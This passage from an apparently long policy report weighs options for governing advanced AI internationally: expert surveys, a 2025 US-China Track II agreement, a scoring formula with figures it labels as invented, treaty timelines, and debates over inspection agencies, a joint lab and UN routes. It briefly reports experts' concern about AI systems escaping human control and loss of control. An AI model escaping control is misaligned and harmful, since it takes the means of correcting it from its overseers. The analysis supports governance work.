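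Those members wanted governments to use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's ability to respond, an idea that later became more important. The sharing would have included every UN member, whereas the channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 includes only those two countries.

The Advisory Body also looked at which countries had taken part in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's AI principles. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. Few of the surveys' respondents were from Africa either. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied under 1 per cent of CFR's respondents, and Africa as a whole supplied only 3 per cent of the Millennium Project's. A government that relies on this evidence knows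 very little about what most of the countries it would invite to join a treaty want the treaty to do.

### What American and Chinese experts agreed in Beijing

Track II talks are unofficial meetings of former officials and other experts, who can explore ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. In October 2025, 16 Chinese and eight American delegates met in Beijing for four days and discussed chips, AI and wireless networks. They agreed on a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). On advanced AI, they recommended that the two countries should:

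- agree not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- start official talks on AI safety and security, concentrating on compatible methods of testing;
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI companies and safety experts, protected from disputes between the two governments;
- promote red lines for AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks;
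- support the global AI summits and work towards a "minimally viable" global governance framework.

The delegates thought compatible testing was more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Each country could keep its own rules and still understand the other's test results.

The first recommendation, a promise never to attack AI data centres, could make a later treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues also want the two leaders to begin by renouncing some cyberattacks, but their later treaty would let members sabotage the computers of a country that was trying to build superintelligence. The promise would rule out one way to do that, so negotiators would have to decide whether an exception for enforcement was worth weakening it.

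The text does not recommend inspections, limits on training, a joint laboratory or penalties. This does not show that the delegates opposed these measures, since either side could have kept them out. The text also does not show how strongly anyone supported each point. The AI recommendations were part of a larger package, in which the delegates also asked for easier exports of chips and rare earths for civilian use and easier visas for Chinese scholars. Some delegates may have accepted a point on AI safety in return for one on trade.

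Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American side. His delegation included a trade association executive, a Stanford researcher, people from investment and insurance, and Paul Triolo, whose views on the incident channel appear in an earlier section. The Chinese side included AI governance specialists from Tsinghua University and people from the semiconductor and electronics industries. None of the 24 delegates represented a company that builds frontier models, although they wanted such companies to join the dialogue on loss of control. The text is therefore good evidence of what well-connected experts can agree on, but weaker evidence of what developers would accept.

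The two governments have since done some of what the delegates asked. Xiao Qian (2026), one of the Chinese delegates, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. Nothing shows that the Track II text caused this decision, but the text showed that experts on both sides considered such talks worthwhile when there were no official ones.

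Another unofficial dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has met 12 times since 2019. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, it continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Its most concrete product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The Beijing delegates ran into the problem the glossary addresses. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two governments could sign a promise to cooperate on it and mean different things.

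The same people often take part in several of these efforts. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Xiao's suggestions in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* include better communication about incidents, joint discussions of safety testing and confidence-building measures for military AI. These overlap with the Beijing text and with the measures American practitioners supported for nuclear command. The overlap between Xiao's articles and the Track II text adds little, since Xiao helped to negotiate the text, but the overlap with the American survey is more informative because its respondents answered separately and in confidence.

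### No survey compares the two countries

No published survey seems yet to have put the same questions about these institutions to experts in the United States and China and compared their answers. The Millennium Project did not report its Chinese participants' ratings separately. In July 2026 Finke was still proposing a survey to ask AI experts in both countries what they thought the risks were and which methods of dealing with them looked most promising. He expected contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thought the survey might also reveal unexpected agreement.

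In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures instead of surveying them. They found people in both countries who worried about AGI, about AI rapidly improving itself, and about systems escaping human control. The statements can't show how common these concerns are, because experts who think the risk is small have less reason to comment on it. Experts in China may also say different things in public than they would in an anonymous survey.

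*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and graded the two countries' agreement on each risk and each approach to governance as strong, moderate or weak. Its aim was to find subjects for talks, so it analyzes only the topics with strong or moderate agreement. This would help a diplomat draw up an agenda, but judging whether a treaty would fail would also require looking at the topics with weak agreement.

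A proper survey would have to define its terms in both languages and ask narrower questions than many existing surveys have. For example, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters whether companies, governments or international institutions should be responsible for managing AI's risks. Supporters of a scientific panel and of a worldwide ban could both have answered "international institutions".

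### Which disagreements are real

The findings on the UN differ partly because each group answered a different question. The Millennium Project's participants judged how effective a new agency would be, and rated a UN agency with partners second of five models. The European specialists rated the importance of "wide multistakeholder cooperation" through the existing system, and put the UN last of five forums. CFR's respondents predicted that a US-China agreement would be likelier than a UN process to drive a binding framework. One person could hold all three views, but there is probably some real disagreement as well, since critics in both the Millennium Project's study and the European one thought the UN too slow.

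The results on standards are easier to reconcile. The European specialists were rating what could be important, and they gave cooperation on standards the highest average rating. CFR's respondents were predicting what would happen, and they expected countries to adopt competing standards. A government could take both results as a reason to work harder on standards or, as the delegates in Beijing did, to settle for compatible testing.

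The disagreement over frontier safety seems more substantial. The Beijing delegates wanted a special dialogue on loss of control, but most of the Europeans who took a side did not want frontier safety to be the main purpose of international cooperation. The wording explains part of the difference, because someone can support a dialogue on a subject without wanting it to be the main purpose of cooperation. But the Europeans also chose other dangers when they had a free choice, and Bengio described a similar split within the UN's scientific panel. States that join the same institution may therefore want it to work on different problems.

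None of the studies in the table asked people to choose among all the main options, from a scientific panel to a halt. The last column shows the option that came first on each study's list. For the two joint texts, it shows the recommendations closest to the options described earlier.

| Study | Type of question | Who answered | What came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project | How effective would each of five models be? | 179 to 190 people per model, few of them AGI specialists | A multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs, by a small margin |
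| Council on Foreign Relations | Who would drive a binding framework, if one emerged? | About 240 people, mostly in North America | A US-China agreement, as a prediction |
| *Governing rapid technological change* | How important could each of five forums be? | 19 European specialists | Standards, level with three other forums; the UN came last |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Which measures would you support for AI in nuclear command? | Up to 111 national security practitioners and experts | Confidence-building measures |
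| UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence | None; members wrote recommendations | Experts whom the Secretary-General appointed | A scientific panel and a policy dialogue |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | None; delegates negotiated a text | 16 Chinese and eight American delegates | Official talks, compatible testing and a ban on some cyberattacks |

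## How to weigh the options

None of the surveys ranked all the main options, so governments must make the comparison themselves. They could do it in five steps:

1. State the harm to be prevented. An incident channel may help if the fear is that one government will mistake another's runaway agent for an attack, but it would do little to stop a secret superintelligence project.
2. Fix the criteria before looking at the options. Officials who choose them afterwards will be tempted to favour the option they already like.
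3. Score each option, described precisely enough that two people would picture the same institution.
4. Vary the weights and the least certain figures, and note when the order changes.
5. Look for options that remain good under several views, including those of the governments that would have to join.

Seven criteria cover most of what governments disagree about:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
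| Risk reduced | If states obey the rules, how much less likely is the harm? |
| Chance of adoption | How likely is the arrangement to start by a given date, with the members it needs? |
| Verifiability | Could members tell whether the others were complying? |
| Time to set up | How long would it take to get from first talks to a working institution? |
| Concentration of power | Could one state, company or official use it to dominate the rest? |
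| Legitimacy | Would the people and states it affects accept its decisions? |
| Ease of reversal | If it turned out to be a mistake, how quickly could members undo it? |

Some scores depend on details that negotiators can change. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that controls on chips can concentrate power, expose secrets and threaten privacy. It recommends exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically and using them only for risks that justify acting in advance. A chip agreement with these safeguards should score better on concentration of power than one without them.

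### A worked example with invented figures

The calculation applied earlier to experts' answers can also combine a government's own estimates:

value = benefit if states keep it × chance of adoption × chance of compliance

The chance of compliance already reflects verifiability, because states cheat less when others would notice, so verifiability should not count separately. Every figure in this table is invented. A benefit of 100 is what a halt would achieve with full compliance.

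| Option | Benefit if kept | Chance of adoption | Chance of compliance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Inspection agency | 40 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Halt | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The channel's lead over the agency is too small to matter, because the agency would come first if its chance of adoption were 26 per cent instead of 25. The halt is well behind, but it would match the channel if its chance of adoption rose to 12 per cent.

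Suppose a serious accident raises the halt's chance of adoption to 20 per cent. Its value becomes 100 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 12, which ranks it first. But the same accident would probably make governments more willing to accept inspections too. If the agency's chance of adoption doubled to 50 per cent, its value would be 14, higher than the halt's. A government should therefore revise its figures for every option after such an accident.

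### Adding the other criteria

The formula leaves out speed, power, legitimacy and reversal. The next table adds invented scores out of 10 for these, where 10 is always best. The first column shows the formula's value, which can exceed 10.

| Option | Value | Speed | Spread of power | Legitimacy | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 7.2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Inspection agency | 7.0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
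| Halt | 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Three governments with different priorities would combine these scores differently. The last column assumes that an accident has raised the halt's chance of adoption to 20 per cent and changed nothing else.

| Priority | Weights | Channel | Agency | Halt | Halt after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Value 60%, the rest 10% each | 7.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
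| Acting quickly | Speed 40%, value 30%, the rest 10% each | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Fairness | Power 30%, legitimacy 30%, value 20%, the rest 10% each | 5.9 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

A weighted average has a serious flaw, because it can rank a harmless but useless option first. A scheme that achieved nothing and scored 9 on the other four criteria would get 7.2 from the government that cares most about fairness, and would beat all three real options. So the channel may not be the safe choice, even though it never ranks below second.

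Governments can avoid this by setting a minimum benefit first. A government that mainly fears superintelligence might reject any option with a benefit below 20, even if states complied with it perfectly. That would rule out the channel as a response to superintelligence, though the government might still want it for other reasons.

### What the formula leaves out

Governments can also adopt more than one option. If they opened a channel and negotiated an agency, the combined value could be up to 14.2, minus any overlap in what the two achieve. Doing both would mainly require the time of diplomats and technical staff, which is a constraint for small countries.

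One option can also make another more likely. Suppose a working channel would raise the chance that the agency is adopted by ten percentage points. That increase is worth 40 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The channel has a 72 per cent chance of being set up and working (0.8 × 0.9), so this effect adds about 2 to the channel's value.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, so the US government may have nothing to send through a safety channel with China. The main federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Both governments would need reporting rules and expert staff to make the channel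 useful, and an inspection agency would need them too.

A failed agreement can do harm, whereas the formula gives it a value of zero. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, while the United States had already given up its own. If a halt failed in this way, the honest states would fall behind and might not know it. Harm from a broken agreement can be included as follows:

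value = adoption × (compliance × benefit − (1 − compliance) × harm)

If a broken halt did 50 units of harm, the halt's value after the accident would be 0.2 × (60 − 20) = 8, still slightly above the channel's original 7.2. If a broken halt did more than 60 units of harm, the channel would be worth more.

States may also comply with a treaty only in part. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but international inspectors later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Lawfare cites Syria, Iran and Russia to argue that plans for an "IAEA for AI" must allow for the known difficulties of existing inspection agencies.

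Detecting a violation may not prevent conflict. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage concluded that a similar agency for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. An agency could still be worth having, but its score should reflect what governments might do with its findings.

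### Would a treaty arrive in time?

An agreement that comes into force after the danger has arrived may be worth very little. The table shows how long three earlier treaties took, and when an AI treaty would come into force if talks began in January 2027 and went at the same pace.

| Treaty | From formal talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | At the same pace, an AI treaty would be in force by |
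|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 to September 1987 | January 1989 | Early 2029 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to July 1968 | March 1970 | Mid-2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 to January 1993 | April 1997 | Early 2044 |

The Montreal Protocol took longer than it appears to have taken, because governments began work on its predecessor, the Vienna Convention, in 1982. Counting from then, the ozone talks took seven years, and an AI treaty on the same schedule would arrive in early 2034. The protocol also dealt with an easier problem. A few companies made most of the chemicals, as a few companies make frontier AI, but the chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes.

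The chemical weapons talks took longest partly because of disputes about inspecting military and private sites, which negotiators of an AI treaty would face too. The convention then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. An AI treaty could save years by taking effect once the United States, China and a few others had ratified it, though it would start with less legitimacy.

Forecasts of advanced AI from 2026 range over more than 20 years:

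- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025, he had said it could be five to ten years away.
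- In an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology site Cybernews, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough.
- The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century.

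Much of this spread comes from different definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Cybernews asked about AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

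If Lifland and colleagues are right, no treaty on the list would have come soon enough. A treaty as quick as the Montreal Protocol might just be in place by Hassabis's date, and even one as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would be in place before 2050. These comparisons leave out the time needed to train inspectors and build equipment, which could add several years to an agreement on data centres.

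A government can include timing in the formula by multiplying each option's value by the chance that the option arrives in time. If an inspection agency would take five years to set up and the government sees a 60 per cent chance of dangerous AI before then, the agency's value falls from 7.0 to 2.8. This slightly understates its value, because a late agency could still restrain later systems. The calculation favours options that states can start immediately and agreements that delay development long enough for slower institutions to be set up.

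### An inspection agency or a joint project first?

In 2026, an advocate of international red lines (limits that no developer may cross) argued that calls for a "CERN for AI" distract from building an inspection body. In the advocate's view, the politically realistic version is a new European laboratory, which would lag behind the leading companies and do little for safety. Pausing development elsewhere and merging the leading companies' work would help much more, but is unrealistic because the companies would resist it. The advocate concluded that governments should agree on red lines now and then set up an agency to verify compliance.

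Agreeing on general terms first and settling the details later has precedents. The EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and the ozone treaties began with a general agreement.

The argument against starting with a joint project assumes that safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, rather than a lack of research, and that catastrophe could be only months or years away. Someone who rejects either assumption might reasonably prefer to start with a joint project.

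*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argued against the first premise before the dispute of 2026, on the grounds that safe frontier AI is an unsolved scientific problem that regulation alone will not fix. This is a strong point, because inspectors can check how much computing power a company used but do not yet have a test that proves a model safe, and a joint project might produce one.

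The urgency premise also favours an agency only if governments can set one up sooner than they can set up a laboratory, and the IAEA's slow start gives some reason to doubt that they can. If catastrophe is months away, both would arrive too late.

Supporters of a single project also argue that it could be better protected and more open to its members than several rival companies. Brundage describes such a collaboration in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, though he offers it as one scenario for discussion and does not fully defend it.

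Belfield proposes building both an inspection agency and a joint project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. The two are meant to reinforce each other, and the project would take over the training of frontier models.

If governments can negotiate only one of the two, it should be the agency. A project meant to replace private development depends on inspections anyway, because someone has to check that nobody else is exceeding the limit. But governments need not delay a safety research centre, which requires no treaty and could develop the tests that inspectors lack.

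### A US-China agreement or a UN process?

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the computing power and could restrain each other without waiting for 191 other states. A recent UN vote suggests how hard wider agreement would be to reach. In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text, which Russia drafted, opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), which reports 42 abstentions rather than 47. The full Assembly will consider the text in December, but such resolutions are not binding,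 and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, objected to this one.

However, a bilateral agreement can depend heavily on two leaders. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Inspections would have to continue after both leave office. Lee and Hedlin also expect the United States and China to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements.

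The best argument for the UN is that two countries alone cannot stop everyone else from developing advanced AI. They would need the cooperation of chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan, and of any country where developers might build data centres to escape the rules. Those countries have more reason to cooperate with rules they helped to write. China also wants the UN at the centre. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October Beijing published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

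The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two routes. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a stronger promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

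That order seems right for inspections and limits on training AI models, which don't work unless the United States and China accept them. It is less suitable for sharing benefits or training officials, because the UN can start on those without a deal between the two powers. Starting early might also make other countries more willing to accept a deal later.

### Act now, or prepare for a crisis?

Those who want an agreement now argue that the first serious accident could be irreversible. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped launch an appeal for red lines in September 2025, as saying the goal is "not to react after a major incident occurs". The appeal asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and by early December they had not. In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause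 in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

Support for restraint has grown over the past year, even within the industry. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, though the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Waiting would also make a limit harder to enforce.

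People who favor preparing for a crisis doubt that governments will accept strict limits before one happens. Trump still rejects international regulation, and Scher and colleagues say their own proposed halt "is not going to be implemented tomorrow" and offer it as an end goal. A treaty that leaders sign reluctantly might also be weak, and it could let them claim they had dealt with the problem.

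A crisis can speed up diplomacy if the groundwork is ready. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was in force by October. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the treaty covered only tests they could already check for. They left out underground tests because they still disagreed about inspections.

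For AI, preparation would mean drafting the agreement, testing monitoring equipment, training inspectors and deciding what would bring the agreement into effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

A treaty could require a pause if a model crossed an agreed line in a test, without waiting for a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti that scientists should design tests whose results would convince policymakers that a model is too dangerous. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to an AI system could make a biological weapon, though a real trial would have to stop well short of a working weapon.

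Both sides' plans need tested monitoring equipment and trained inspectors, so governments should start on those now whichever side they take. The sides disagree mainly about how much political effort to put into a binding treaty before a crisis. Someone who thinks the world might not recover from the first disaster should put a great deal into it, even if the chance of success is low, while someone who expects several survivable accidents first can put more effort into preparation.

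### How far expert ratings should count

Experts can help most with questions that can be checked against evidence, and their opinions should count for less where the answer depends on values or on what a few leaders decide.

| Criterion | Weight for expert ratings | What else to use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduced | Moderate, from AI and security specialists | Incident reports and tests of models |
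| Chance of adoption | Low to moderate | The record of similar treaties, and private talks with governments |
| Verifiability | High, from engineers and former inspectors | Trials in real data centres |
| Time to set up | Low | How long earlier institutions took |
| Concentration of power | Moderate, from lawyers | The voting rules, worked through case by case |
| Legitimacy | Low | The views of governments and the public in every region |
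| Ease of reversal | Moderate, from lawyers | The terms for leaving, and what members would have dismantled by then |

Legitimacy has a low rating because the surveys so far include hardly anyone from Africa and provide little information about opinion in China. Asking Kenyans is a better way to learn whether Kenya would accept an inspection agency than relying on an expert's prediction.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive affect several criteria, and they have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and they were only slightly off. Developments they expected in six months tended to take between six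 and 18 months.

This is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but 18 months is a brief test, and company leaders have other motives for what they say. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. A government should therefore check whether its preferred option would be worth having if AGI arrived in 2028, and also if it arrived in 2050.

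The government should test the other ratings in the same way, using the range of answers rather than the median alone. Suppose experts' estimates of the inspection agency's chance of adoption run from 10 to 40 per cent. In the worked example, the agency's value would then lie between 2.8, which puts it last, and 11.2, which puts it first. The ranking would still be unsettled, but the government would know which figure to investigate next.
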